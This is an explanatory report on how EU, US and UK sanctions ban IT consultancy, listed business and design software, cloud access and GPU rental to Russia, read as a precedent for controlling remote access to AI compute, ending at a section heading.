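# Bans on cloud and IT services to Russia as a precedent for controlling access to AI compute

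## What is a services ban, and how does it differ from an export control?

A services ban is a sanction that forbids companies from supplying a type of service to a target, whether or not goods cross a border. An export control is a licensing rule attached to an item, which can be a good, software or technical knowledge. It applies when someone exports the item, re-exports it from one foreign country to another, or transfers it within a country. The European Union and the United States have used both against Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The EU's services ban first covered accounting and management consulting. The bans have since spread to IT consultancy, then to business and design software used over the internet and, in the EU since November 2025, to hosted AI models and rented AI chips.

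These bans matter for AI policy because a company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent one that stays abroad and use it over a network, which is called remote access. The US has tightened its controls on advanced chips for China in steps since October 2022, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, acknowledged in a November press release that cloud computing has made it "increasingly possible" to use advanced American computing from data centres outside the restricted countries (BIS, 2026). A services ban targets the rental itself, and Russia is the case in which the EU and the US have written such bans for IT, one service at a time.

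### One firm, four transactions

Suppose an engineering firm in Moscow that designs pumps wants design software and computing power. It can buy an AI chip and have a dealer ship it. It can download a computer-aided design program. It can use the same program through a web browser, with the software running on the vendor's servers. Or it can rent a chip in a Frankfurt data centre and run its simulations there.

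Export controls typically apply to physical goods, such as chips. The sender needs a licence before a controlled chip leaves the country, and the controls continue to apply after it has been exported. Under the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a dealer in a third country who sends a controlled American chip on to Moscow needs a licence for that re-export too. Smugglers evade these rules, but the rules clearly apply to such shipments.

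An item-based export control also covers software downloads, because a copy of the program moves from a server in one country to a computer in another. BIS's *EAR99 Software Controls* (2024) lists twelve kinds of business and design software, including computer-aided design, that have needed a licence for Russia and Belarus since 16 September 2024. EAR99 is the residual class for ordinary commercial items that do not appear on the US control list. The requirement covers software "in tangible or intangible form" and its updates.

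The rule largely stops applying when customers use software through a browser. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) concerns online shops whose customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it. The foreign user sends data to the American server, which sends processed data back. Because the program itself never moves, BIS found no export of software and hence no basis for a licence requirement, even for foreign government users of restricted encryption software. BIS added that some technology might cross the border in the process.

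BIS had settled the question of rented computing five years earlier. Replying to an inquiry about grid and cloud computing, BIS (2009) reasoned that someone who provides computing capacity is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The service therefore fell outside the EAR. The provider did not have to ask about a customer's nationality, and did not count as the exporter of any results the customer took home. This reasoning leaves a gap in the case of the Moscow firm, which can use the chip every day even though the chip was lawfully shipped to Germany and has not moved since.

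The qualifications in the 2009 letter show how far an item-based rule can cover services. A provider that sends a customer its own unpublished software or manuals is exporting them. Americans also need a licence for any service they know will directly assist missile work in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. This licence requirement is a service-based rule within the export-control regulations, but it applies only if the provider knows what the service will be used for, and a cloud company may know very little about that.

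The letter also addressed an early attempt to control remote access through export rules on the computers themselves. One licence exception let companies export computers on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. BIS accepted that this condition became impractical once cloud services spread each job over a changing pool of machines, and it declined to apply the condition where nobody could tell which machine a user had reached.

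Since 19 November 2026, BIS has had a stronger rule based on the same idea. Morrison Foerster explains that an exporter now needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The rule still applies to the export, re-export or transfer of a chip, not to the rental of computing power.

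Near the end of its 2009 letter, BIS told the inquirer that the service might need a licence from the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which runs US sanctions. OFAC's *Determination Pursuant to Section 1(a)(ii) of Executive Order 14071* (2024) forbids Americans and American companies anywhere in the world, and anyone operating from US territory, to supply certain IT and software services to people or companies in Russia. Whether the ban applies depends on who provides the service, what kind of service it is and where the customer is, not on where the server is or whether anything has moved.

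So the services ban covers the design program used in the browser, which the export control does not. The two American rules complement each other. BIS refers readers with questions about cloud services to OFAC's determination, which covers the same software and took effect four days before the licence requirement for downloads. OFAC's determination does not mention renting chips, such as the one in Frankfurt, but the EU ban has explicitly covered this since November 2025.

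European law distinguishes less sharply between items and services. Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014, the EU's main sanctions law on trade with Russia, bans both listed services and listed software. The European Commission explains in *Provision of Services* (2026), its official Q&A on the article, that the software ban applies to any form of delivery, including the cloud. A European vendor therefore cannot avoid the ban by giving a Moscow firm access through a browser instead of a download.

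An export control continues to apply to a chip however many times it changes hands. A services ban binds only people and companies within the issuing government's jurisdiction, so a provider with no American or European connection can rent computing power to a Moscow firm without breaking the ban, even if it uses American chips. However, a services ban can end access that a customer already has, because the provider can stop supplying the service at any time. An export control can't retrieve a chip that has already reached Moscow.

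### What a cloud provider can see

Under a services ban, the provider must work out which customers and uses are covered, and how much it can tell depends on what it sells. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides cloud services into the usual three layers according to what the provider and the customer each control.

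In software as a service (SaaS), the customer uses an application that the provider runs, and controls at most a few settings. In platform as a service (PaaS), customers bring their own applications and run them with programming languages and tools that the provider supports. The provider keeps control of the servers, operating systems and storage. In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents processing power, storage and networks, and can run almost anything on them, including its own operating system. The provider controls little beyond the underlying equipment. GPU rental, the paid remote use of graphics processors or similar AI chips, usually belongs to this last layer. (The Commission also writes "IaaS" for "Inference-as-a-Service", by which it means access to a hosted AI model. In Mell and Grance's scheme that sits closer to SaaS.)

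The more of a service a cloud provider controls, the more it can usually see of what the customer does with it. A SaaS vendor knows that the Moscow firm is using a design program, because the vendor runs the program and may well store the firm's drawings. A platform provider knows at least which of its tools a customer uses. An infrastructure provider can tell how much processing an account has used and for how long, since Mell and Grance count metering among the essential characteristics of any cloud, but it is harder for the provider to know what the processors were doing. The inquirer in 2008 told BIS that a provider of computing capacity has "no visibility to the actual application run by the customer". BIS relied on that description in its reply without testing it, so it is better evidence of how the industry presented itself than of what a determined provider could find out.

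These differences affect how a government should word a ban. A ban on named kinds of software is fairly easy to apply at the top layer, where the vendor knows its own product. It is harder to apply at lower layers, where the Moscow firm could rent a plain server and install its own copy of the design program without giving the provider any obvious sign. A ban on a purpose, such as training a model for military use, would be harder still for an infrastructure provider to apply. A ban on a type of hardware avoids this problem, since a provider always knows whether it is renting out a GPU. The Commission words its examples in *Provision of Services* largely this way, listing GPU-powered virtual machines, whole "bare metal" servers and time on supercomputers.

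Providers at every layer have trouble identifying their customers. Mell and Grance also count self-service as essential to a cloud, meaning that customers take computing power as they need it without dealing with anyone at the provider. The provider therefore has to judge from the account details, payment and network address whether a customer is a Russian company.

### Who makes the rules and who enforces them

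The European Commission proposes EU sanctions in numbered packages. The Council, where the member states' governments sit, adopts them, and each state enforces them separately. A package usually amends older laws. The 21st, adopted in July 2026, amended Regulation 833/2014 through a new regulation listed in Global Sanctions' *EU adopts 21st Russia sanctions package* (2026).

EU sanctions need unanimous approval, so each member government has a veto. Hungary and Slovakia held up the 20th package for months (IntelliNews, *EU's 20th Russia sanction package introduces full crypto ban*, 2026). It was adopted on 23 April (EEAS, *Russian energy revenues, trade, crypto and military industries targeted*, 2026) and included a ban on managed cybersecurity services (DLA Piper, *20th package of EU sanctions against Russia*). The Commission's summary of the 21st package lists no new ban on IT, cloud or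 AI services (European Commission, *EU adopts 21st package of sanctions against Russia*, 2026). Press accounts of the 22nd package, which the Commission proposed on 23 November, do not mention one either, and the services ban in that package concerns energy infrastructure (Xinhua, *European Commission proposes 22nd round of sanctions against Russia*, 2026). The 22nd package also needs the approval of every member state (h.ua, *Єврокомісія представила 22-й пакет санкцій проти Росії*, 2026).

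Once a rule is in force, national authorities apply it. Some activities are covered by an exemption, which applies automatically. Others are covered by a derogation, which means the company must first get an authorisation from its national authority. An authorisation is valid only in the country that grants it, so a company serving a Russian customer from three member states has to apply three times. National authorities must also decide case by case. The Commission notes in *Provision of Services* that Regulation 833/2014 has no equivalent of the American practice of authorising a whole class of transactions at once.

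That American instrument is the general licence, a standing permission that anyone who meets its terms can use without applying. It belongs to a system that gives the executive far more power. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president restrict dealings with foreign parties after declaring a national emergency. Executive Order 14071 of 6 April 2022 prohibited new investment in Russia and allowed the Treasury to ban categories of services later. OFAC used that power for IT in June 2024, in consultation with the State Department. The two-page document, signed by OFAC's director, was not put to a vote in any legislature, and no other government could veto it.

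Export controls are administered separately by BIS, which writes the Export Administration Regulations, decides which items need a licence for which destinations, and rules on the applications. The two systems sometimes overlap. The November 2026 rule on chips in data centres is a Commerce Department regulation, but BIS describes it as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council.

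### The main steps, 2022 to December 2026

| Date | Issuer | Step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April 2022 | US | Executive Order 14071 creates the power to ban categories of services to Russia | OFAC |
| 4 June 2022 | EU | Article 5n begins, with accounting, consulting and public relations | *Provision of Services* |
| 7 October 2022 | EU | Ban extends to IT consultancy; older contracts must end by 8 January 2023 | *Provision of Services* |
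| 19 December 2023 | EU | Ban extends to business management and industrial design software; older contracts must end by 20 March 2024 | *Provision of Services* |
| 12 June 2024 | US | OFAC signs its determination on IT and software services | OFAC |
| 12 September 2024 | US | The determination takes effect | OFAC |
| 16 September 2024 | US | Export licence requirement begins for the same kinds of software | BIS |
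| 20 July 2025 | EU | Ban extends to certain banking and financial software; older contracts must end by 30 September 2025 | *Provision of Services* |
| 25 November 2025 | EU | Ban on AI services, high-performance computing (including GPU rental) and quantum computing starts to apply | *Provision of Services* |
| 23 April 2026 | EU | 20th package adds managed cybersecurity services | EEAS; DLA Piper |
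| 19 November 2026 | US | Export control begins on chips for data centres that serve companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries | Morrison Foerster |
| 23 November 2026 | EU | Commission proposes a 22nd package, with a services ban on energy infrastructure | Xinhua |

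## What did the EU ban between 2022 and 2024, and did that include the cloud?

For its first eighteen months, the EU's ban under Article 5n covered work done by people, such as accountants, lawyers and programmers, but not cloud services. A Russian company could still rent servers and use online software from European providers without breaching the article. In December 2023 the Council extended the ban to certain business and design software, in any form the vendor delivers it, including online. It still did not ban plain cloud storage or ordinary server rental.

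### From accountants to programmers

The June 2022 version of Article 5n banned accounting, auditing, bookkeeping, tax consulting, management consulting and public relations. Management consulting included advice on production and on running projects, so a German consultancy could no longer advise the Moscow pump maker on how to organise its factory. The German company that sold the pump maker its software could continue to do so.

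In *Provision of Services*, the Commission defined these terms using a 2005 EU regulation on balance-of-payments statistics. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/1904* (2022) extended the ban to IT consultancy, legal advice, architecture and engineering from 7 October 2022. The Commission defines IT consultancy using the United Nations' provisional Central Product Classification of 1991, a statistical list that gives each type of good and service a code. It had published that definition by 24 October, judging by the dates in the December 2022 edition of *Provision of Services*.

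The definition has two halves. One is help with installing computers and networks. The other, "software implementation", follows a program through its whole life:

- general advice before a system exists
- analysis of what the client needs
- design of the system
- programming, which means writing, debugging, testing and documenting the code
- maintenance, including technical help with software already in use

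The ban on "IT consultancy" therefore covers more than advice. A Polish software house that writes a control program for the pump maker is providing IT consultancy, even if it gives no advice. The ban also applies to individuals, so an EU citizen who writes code as an employee of a Russian company is providing it with a banned service. Since June 2024, the article has exempted EU citizens who already lived in Russia before the invasion and work there for a Western-controlled employer.

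Suppliers with older contracts had three more months, until 8 January 2023, to end them. In that time, the regulation allowed only services "strictly necessary" to end a contract, and the Commission takes "strictly" to mean that there is no other way to end it.

The Commission says cloud services are "in general not covered" by the ban's definition of IT consultancy. It gives no reason beyond the definition itself, but one may be that every item listed there is work someone does for a client: advising, designing, coding or repairing. A cloud provider that lets a customer log in to a running machine does none of these. For more than a year, Article 5n therefore stopped a European engineer from helping the pump maker set up its own servers, but a European host could still rent it servers in Frankfurt.

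### The software ban of December 2023

*Council Regulation (EU) 2023/2878* (2023) closed part of that gap. It added Article 5n(2b), renumbered 5n(3) in October 2025, under which nobody bound by EU law may "sell, supply, transfer, export, or provide" listed software to the Russian government or to entities established in Russia. The bans on services use only the verb "provide". The longer list of verbs suits software better because a vendor may sell a copy, send one abroad, or keep the program on its own servers and provide access.

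The European Commission's guidance document *Software* (2024) mentions delivery by flash drive, email or download from a cloud. The current edition of its guidance *Provision of Services* adds software as a service, which is how the ban covers the cloud.

The list itself is in Annex XXXIX of the regulation. As first adopted, it named twelve types of software in two groups.

| Type | What it does |
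|---|---|
| **Enterprise management** | |
| Enterprise resource planning (ERP) | Runs a company's orders, stock, purchasing and finances in one system |
| Customer relationship management (CRM) | Tracks customers, sales and enquiries |
| Business intelligence (BI) | Turns company data into reports and charts |
| Supply chain management (SCM) | Plans and follows goods from suppliers to buyers |
| Enterprise data warehouse (EDW) | Gathers data from many systems in one store for analysis |
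| Computerised maintenance management (CMMS) | Schedules inspections and repairs of equipment |
| Project management | Assigns tasks, deadlines and budgets |
| Product lifecycle management (PLM) | Keeps a product's designs and records from first idea to retirement |
| **Design and manufacturing** | |
| Building information modelling (BIM) | Models a building and its parts in three dimensions |
| Computer-aided design (CAD) | Draws parts and products |
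| Computer-aided manufacturing (CAM) | Turns drawings into instructions for machine tools |
| Engineer to order (ETO) | Handles products designed afresh for each customer |

Both groups also include the "typical components" of such suites. The annex lists accounting, fleet management, logistics and human resources as examples for enterprise software, so a vendor cannot avoid the ban by selling a payroll module on its own. The second group covers software used in media, education and entertainment as well as in factories and construction.

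The annex classifies software by purpose, with no threshold for size or sophistication, so a CRM system for a shop with five employees is covered just as one for an oil company is. It does not list word processors, email, web browsers or operating systems. Project management software is listed, but under a heading for systems that steer "all processes happening in an enterprise". A simple online task board steers few of those processes, so whether it is banned depends on whether the heading limits the items under it. The Commission's guidance does not address that question.

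The software ban covers updates too. In 2022 the Council had exempted services needed for certain software updates for civilian users, and the 2023 regulation deleted that exemption. The Commission describes the purpose as depriving Russian recipients of "the latest software development". If the pump maker bought a permanent licence for a design program and runs it on its own computers, it loses only the updates and can keep using its ageing copy. If it subscribes to an online version, it loses the whole program when the vendor closes the account.

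Vendors had until 20 March 2024 to end older contracts, and could again do only what was strictly necessary to end them. The same regulation banned related help, such as technical assistance, brokering and finance. A European bank may not lend the pump maker money for a banned licence, and a reseller may not arrange the purchase from another seller.

In July 2025 the Council added software with certain uses in banking and finance to the annex. Before then, the annex covered the software a Russian bank used for its accounts and customer database, but only because it covered such software for all companies.

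### Where the boundary runs

The two bans partly overlap and leave some gaps. The table shows how they apply to things a Russian company might want to buy. The Commission has not discussed plain storage or ordinary servers by name, so those rows are based on its general answer about the cloud.

| What the company buys | IT consultancy ban | Software ban |
|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf word processor | Outside | Outside |
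| Off-the-shelf CAD program | Outside | Banned, whether downloaded or online |
| Automatic update to the word processor | Outside, if no advice comes with it | Outside |
| Automatic update to the CAD program | Outside, if no advice comes with it | Banned |
| Program written to order | Banned | Also banned if it is of a listed type |
| Plain cloud storage | Outside in general | Outside |
| Hosted enterprise data warehouse | Outside in general | Banned |
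| Rented server without AI chips | Outside in general | Outside |

The first ban doesn't cover off-the-shelf software, because the UN classification puts its retail sale under a separate code. It doesn't cover automatic updates either, because they involve no advice to the customer. But if the vendor wrote the original program to order, writing an update is more of the same work, so the ban applies.

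The annex does not mention renting storage space for files, but that service is close to data warehousing, which it does list. If the provider adds tools that gather a company's sales and stock records into one place for analysis, the service starts to look like a data warehouse or business intelligence, even though the files may be the same.

Rented servers usually come with technical support. The UN list treats technical help with software in use as maintenance, which the Commission confirms is banned. A European host could therefore rent the pump maker a server, but its engineers would probably breach Article 5n if they helped configure a database on it. This restriction is easier for large cloud platforms, whose customers mostly serve themselves, than for a small hosting company that sells personal service.

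The pump maker might install its own copy of the CAD program on the server, in which case the host has not supplied the program. The ban on related help also covers "other services related to" listed software, but only where they help provide that software to a Russian recipient. Renting out a blank machine does not obviously do that. Renting one to a dealer who will use it to deliver CAD subscriptions to Russian factories comes much closer, and Article 12 of the regulation separately forbids knowingly and intentionally taking part in circumvention.

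The later bans on GPU rental and managed cybersecurity have narrowed what a host can sell.

The restrictions also depend on who the customer is. The bans on services and software apply to Russian companies regardless of size or sector, but not to private individuals, so a hobbyist in Kazan can still subscribe to a CAD program. The restrictions are strictest for the Russian government. The current Article 5n(4) requires prior authorisation for any service to it that the article does not already ban, which would include plain cloud storage for a ministry. The Commission says this even covers public utilities for a Russian embassy.

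### Legal certainty and a list from 1991

The UN's list was a reasonable one to borrow because it existed before the war, is public, and breaks a vague phrase into classes that a lawyer can compare with a contract. The Commission can therefore answer the question about off-the-shelf software by citing a code number.

But the list describes the software trade of 1991. It includes buying a ready-made program, having one written, or combining the two, but not using a program that stays on someone else's computer. The Commission therefore had to work out where cloud services belong, and because it qualified its answer with "in general", companies have to guess at the exceptions.

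The binding article of 2022 also leaves "IT consultancy services" undefined. Recital 19 explains the term briefly, but it is part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret a regulation and creates no rules of its own. The recital cites the UN classification when it explains architecture and engineering, but not when it describes IT consultancy in similar terms. The full list of classes appears only in the Commission's guidance, which does not bind courts.

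Under Recital 19, technical assistance for goods exported to Russia remains legal as long as the goods themselves are legal to sell. But the first item in the definition of IT consultancy is help with installing computer hardware. A company that sold the pump maker permitted office equipment in 2022 could therefore cite the recital as a reason to send a technician or as a reason not to.

The software ban is clearer in this respect because its list is part of the law. The bans on AI services and GPU rental are also clearer, because the Council described them in the article itself.

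### How courts have read Article 5n

The main rulings on Article 5n concern the ban on legal advice, which lawyers challenged in court. These rulings still give some idea of how EU judges would approach a dispute over IT.

In *Jemerak* (C-109/23), decided on 5 September 2024, the Court of Justice considered whether the ban on legal advice covers notaries who authenticate the sale of property owned by a company established in Russia. According to *Provision of Services*, this work may fall outside the ban if the notary is independent and impartial, has a legal duty to do it and gives no advice to promote a party's interests. An interpreter who translates during the authentication is also outside the ban. The Court reasoned that interpreting is not a legal profession, so it cannot include legal advice in the ordinary meaning of the term.

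The Court looked at what the provider does and declined to extend the ban to a related service that a banned one might depend on. That approach supports the Commission's view on the cloud, since renting out a server is not consultancy just because consultants need servers. It gives less support to the Commission's view on programming, which few people would call "consultancy" in ordinary speech. But a programmer who made that argument would have to overcome recital 19, which expressly includes software development.

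The Dutch-speaking bar of Brussels, the Paris bar and the lawyers' association ACE asked the General Court, the EU's lower court, to annul the legal-advice ban. On 2 October 2024 the court upheld the ban and confirmed everyone's right to a lawyer for conducting, pre-empting or anticipating court proceedings, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgments, *Restrictive measures in response to the war in Ukraine* (2024). The exemption for such cases is fairly wide. It includes early consultations on whether proceedings are likely and how to avoid them, according to Mondaq's *EU sanctions update*.

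Two parts of the judgment matter beyond the legal profession. The lawyers objected to needing a national authority's permission to act for some clients. According to Global Arbitration News' *General Court of the European Union* (2024), the General Court held that this procedure does not in itself breach professional secrecy or the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, but told member states to respect the Charter when they apply it. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case T-797/22 / Judgment* also lists legal certainty among the issues in the Brussels case, which the court dismissed.

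If a ban on legal advice can survive a court challenge, a vendor of accounting software would seem to have a weaker case, since it could not cite the special role of lawyers in a democracy. The question is still open, however, because the Brussels and Paris bars appealed. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Hearing* notice listed both cases for 14 July 2026.

### Exemptions and derogations

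Most of the automatic exemptions in Article 5n are of little use to IT companies. Those for the right of defence and access to courts apply to legal advice and to the accounting and consulting services banned in June 2022. Another covers public health emergencies, natural disasters and urgent threats to safety or the environment. It applied to IT consultancy in 2022, but the Commission's January 2026 overview lists it for software, engineering, technical testing and satellite services and does not mention IT consultancy. A company asked to provide IT consultancy in an emergency would do well to check that the exemption still applies.

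For everything else a company needs a derogation. A national authority can grant one for IT consultancy or listed software if it is necessary for one of these purposes:

- humanitarian aid, or civil society work that directly promotes democracy, human rights or the rule of law in Russia
- the diplomatic missions of the EU, its members and partner countries in Russia, or international organisations
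- critical energy supply in the EU, or its purchases of titanium, aluminium, copper, nickel, palladium and iron ore
- infrastructure, hardware and software that are critical for health, safety or the environment
- civil nuclear power, including Hungary's Paks II plant
- telecommunications services by EU operators, including their security, and data centre services in the EU
- the exclusive use of Russian companies that Western companies own or control

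The grounds on metals and energy protect the EU's own supplies. For example, a Russian nickel producer could keep a European ERP system if an authority accepts that the EU's nickel imports depend on it. There are also two narrower derogations separate from these grounds. An authority may permit listed software that Russian nationals need to contribute to international open-source projects. It may also permit IT consultancy, but not listed software, for Russian embassies and consulates in the EU.

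The ground for Western-owned companies matters most commercially, and it changed from an exemption to a derogation. In October 2022 the Council let European providers serve these companies without authorisation if the owner came from the EU, the European Economic Area, Switzerland or a listed partner country. The December 2023 regulation set this exemption to end on 20 June 2024, and the Council later extended it to 30 September 2024. Providers have needed an authorisation since then.

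Joint control is enough to qualify, so a Russian joint venture between an EU company and, say, an Indian one can still receive services, provided they are for its exclusive use. But these services now need authorisation. A Munich manufacturer that runs one ERP system for the whole group could previously give its Moscow plant access without applying. It now has to apply in every member state from which the group provides part of the service, although an authority may cover similar services for the same Russian client in one authorisation.

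## What did the US Treasury ban in 2024, and what did it leave open?

In June 2024 the US Treasury banned Americans from providing IT consultancy or custom software design to anyone in Russia. It also banned technical support and online access for twelve types of business and design software. The ban took effect on 12 September 2024. It does not mention rented servers or AI models, so its wording still allows an American cloud provider to rent a bare GPU server to a Russian company, unless the US has separately "blocked" that company by freezing its assets and forbidding dealings with it.

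### How Executive Order 14071 works

President Joe Biden's 2022 order, *Prohibiting New Investment in and Certain Services to the Russian Federation*, let the Treasury ban "any category of services" to anyone in Russia but did not specify any categories. The Treasury delegates that choice to OFAC. A new ban needs only a page or two to name the category, list any exclusions and set a start date, because the order already contains the other terms.

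The order applies to every "United States person", which means an American citizen or permanent resident anywhere in the world, a company organised under American law (including its foreign branches), or anyone who is in the United States. This includes an American programmer working for a Dubai company. It excludes a subsidiary incorporated in Ireland, but the subsidiary's American parent may not approve, finance, facilitate or guarantee a sale that the parent could not make itself. The order also bans evasion and conspiracy, and it overrides existing contracts, so an American vendor halfway through a five-year subscription has to stop supplying it unless OFAC permits otherwise.

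OFAC first used the power on 8 May 2022, to ban services in accounting, management consulting and the setting up of trusts and companies. It added quantum computing in September 2022 and architecture and engineering in May 2023, according to TURBOFAC's *OFAC FAQ 1059*, a copy of OFAC's guidance on a website for sanctions lawyers. The IT ban followed in June 2024, and a ban on petroleum services in January 2025.

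### The quantum computing ban of 2022

The quantum ban is an early American example of restricting services for a type of computing. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to work on certain problems that ordinary computers handle badly. OFAC's *Prohibitions Related to Certain Quantum Computing Services* (2022) forbids Americans to supply "quantum computing services" to anyone in Russia but does not define the term. It took effect on 15 October 2022, about three years before the EU banned quantum computing services.

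OFAC's guidance, which TURBOFAC reproduces, defines quantum computing services to include "infrastructure, web hosting, or data processing services" related to quantum computing, as well as programming, repairs and the management of computing facilities. The definition also covers services connected with supplying the machines, their electronics and their refrigeration systems. If the Moscow pump maker wanted to run calculations over the internet on a quantum computer in New York State, the ban would apply whatever software the firm used and whatever it was calculating.

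TURBOFAC's commentary warns that "related to" could have an extremely broad meaning, because OFAC did not specify how close the link to quantum computing must be. It adds that OFAC interpreted the same words pragmatically in its guidance on accounting and consulting.

On the day it signed the ban, OFAC took a second measure against the Russian quantum industry. Its *Publication of Russian Harmful Foreign Activities Sanctions Regulations Determinations* (2022) made anyone the Treasury finds to be operating in that sector liable to blocking under an older executive order. Blocking cuts off a named person or company from almost all American business, whereas the services ban restricts what Americans may sell to any customer in Russia.

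### What the 2024 determination bans

OFAC's *Prohibition on Certain Information Technology and Software Services* (2024) has two parts. The first bans "IT consultancy and design services", regardless of the software involved. Miller & Chevalier's *OFAC Announces Prohibitions on Provision of Certain IT and Software Services* (2024), a law firm's client alert, warns cloud companies about this part in particular, because it can apply to them even if none of their products are on the list of restricted software.

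In its published questions and answers, OFAC defines consultancy as technical advice, for example on which hardware and software to buy or how to integrate and secure systems. Expert testimony on an IT dispute also counts. Design includes writing code for a custom application, structuring a database or website, and adapting or installing an existing program so that it works with the client's systems. For example, an American employee of a foreign company may not design a Russian company's sales website.

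The second part bans "IT support services" and "cloud-based services", but only for covered software, which means the same twelve types of enterprise management and design software that the EU listed in December 2023. Support includes troubleshooting, patches, upgrades, computer repairs and data recovery. OFAC defines cloud-based services to include "the delivery of software via the internet or over the cloud" and gives SaaS as its example.

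The American ban is narrower than the European one in one respect, because it separates technical support from IT consultancy. Both bans borrow from the United Nations' classification of products, but OFAC uses codes that put technical support in its own class, while the European definition of IT consultancy includes it. If the pump maker's word processor keeps crashing, an American technician may therefore fix it, but a German one may not.

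OFAC's examples of banned support and cloud services are:

- selling a Russian company a subscription to cloud-based ERP software
- sending it a patch for a bug in its CAD software
- helping it with technical problems in its human resources software, even if the helper is an American working for a foreign company

Human resources software is not named among the twelve types. The example suggests OFAC treats it as part of a larger enterprise suite, as the EU's annex explicitly does. Miller & Chevalier note that the rule is straightforward for CAD but that other categories have no regulatory definition, so companies have to infer what those categories cover from a few examples.

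OFAC also lists services that remain legal. An American company may provide internet access, domain name services and virtual private networks (VPNs) to Russian customers, and it may let them keep using free web applications for email, spreadsheets and documents. It may also sell a Russian company a subscription to cloud-based electronic health records. Organisations pay for and use that product, so it falls outside the ban because of the type of software it is. Allowing VPNs helps Russians reach websites their government blocks, but a VPN also hides the network address that a cloud provider might use to locate a customer.

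Unlike the EU's software ban, the American one has no general exception for private individuals. The executive order defines a "person" as an individual or an entity, so a hobbyist in Kazan who can still subscribe to a European CAD program could not, under the order as written, subscribe to an American one. OFAC's examples don't make clear whether the ban reaches individuals, because the prohibited cases all involve Russian companies and the permitted cases that mention individuals involve software the ban doesn't cover.

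### The three exclusions

The determination does not cover services to an entity in Russia that a US person owns or controls. It also does not cover services for closing or selling an entity that Russians neither own nor control, so a French retailer leaving Russia can keep its American IT consultants until it has sold its shops there. The quantum ban has the same two exclusions.

The third exclusion covers services for software that the Commerce Department allows into Russia. It also covers services for software outside the department's export rules, such as some foreign-made programs, if those rules would allow the software into Russia were they to apply. OFAC's *What is covered by the exclusions under 3(i) and 3(ii)* (2024) explains that the Commerce Department's own exceptions therefore apply to the services ban too. One of them covers wholly owned Russian subsidiaries of companies headquartered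 in the US or in a country on either of two lists of US partners.

The US rule is more permissive than EU law. An American vendor can serve the Moscow plant of a Munich manufacturer without authorisation if the plant is a civilian business and wholly German-owned. A German vendor, or the Munich parent itself, would need authorisation to serve the same plant.

OFAC and the Commerce Department have different ownership rules. Suppose an American company owns 60% of a Russian factory and a local partner owns the rest. OFAC's first exclusion lets an American vendor give the factory access to CAD software through a browser. But the vendor would need a licence to send the factory a copy of the same program, because the Commerce Department's exception for subsidiaries does not apply to companies with partial local ownership.

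The third exclusion is less clear about software that needs no export licence. If "otherwise authorized" covered all such software, Americans could freely write most ordinary custom software for Russian companies, and the first part of the ban would prohibit little. OFAC's example of the banned sales website suggests that it reads the exclusion more narrowly.

### Is the ban still in force?

The determination has no expiry date and appears to still be in force, with its original wording, in December 2026. OFAC's main explanation of the second part, *What activities are considered prohibited “IT support services” and “cloud-based services”*, was still online in June 2026, without the update date that OFAC adds to amended answers. It also says how OFAC "intends to define" the key terms, which suggests that the regulations OFAC promised in 2024 have not replaced the guidance.

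A Mondaq survey dated 2 December 2025 lists Russia licences and published answers that OFAC changed that year, none of which concerns the IT ban. The changes OFAC announced in 2026 mostly concern energy. OFAC's *Cuba Designation; Russia-related Designations Removals and Designation Update* (2026) amended licences for the Sakhalin-2 gas project and civil nuclear power in June. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) covered the oil company Lukoil in September, and Mr. Sanctions' *October 21, 2026* (2026) records another revision of a Lukoil licence a month later. On 9 October, OFAC's *General License No. 135* (2026) permitted trade in Russian diesel until April 2027, which would have been unnecessary if the underlying Russia regulations had lapsed.

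### Who controls which form of the software

The Commerce Department also took a new step by requiring a licence for copies of the same software. Before September 2024, most ordinary commercial software needed no licence for Russia, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Sanctions Against Russia and Belarus* (2024). The requirement also covers updates because software needs them regularly to work properly.

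BIS normally refuses these licences. It considers humanitarian uses case by case, and companies that work only in Russian or Belarusian medicine or agriculture need no licence. It predicted five extra applications a year from the software rule. That figure is a poor measure of the trade affected, since few companies are likely to apply for a licence that BIS has announced it will refuse.

BIS has since extended the rule to software for computer-controlled machine tools. Its guidance gives the example of a manufacturer that wants to send free updates to Russian factories that bought its tools legally years ago. The manufacturer needs a licence, even though the software only monitors whether the machines are in working order.

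The table applies BIS's rule and OFAC's ban to things an American company might supply to the Moscow pump maker.

| What the American company supplies | OFAC's services ban | BIS software licence |
|---|---|---|
| ERP system used through a browser | Banned | Not needed |
| Off-the-shelf CAD program on a disk | Outside | Needed |
| Off-the-shelf CAD program by download | Probably banned | Needed |
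| Patch for the CAD program | Banned | Needed |
| Sales website written to order | Banned | Usually not needed |
| Help with a word processor | Outside | Not needed |
| Bare server, with or without GPUs | Probably outside | Not needed |

The download falls under both rules if OFAC's reference to delivering software "via the internet" is literal. BIS's rule also covers Belarus, while OFAC's determination covers only people and companies in Russia. A factory in Minsk therefore needs a licence to receive an American CAD program, but the determination doesn't stop it from using the program online.

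The United Kingdom covers downloads and online use in one ban. It prohibited IT consultancy and design in December 2022 but still had no equivalent software ban in autumn 2024, according to Cleary Trade Watch, a law firm's trade blog. It added one in 2025. The government's *Complying with sectoral software sanctions* (2025) counts downloading, SaaS and access through an app as ways of making listed software available. The British ban also applies to individuals who ordinarily live in Russia. It is stricter than the American one towards a provider's own subsidiaries, since a British-owned company in Russia generally cannot use the software without an exception or a government licence.

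### Communications and information

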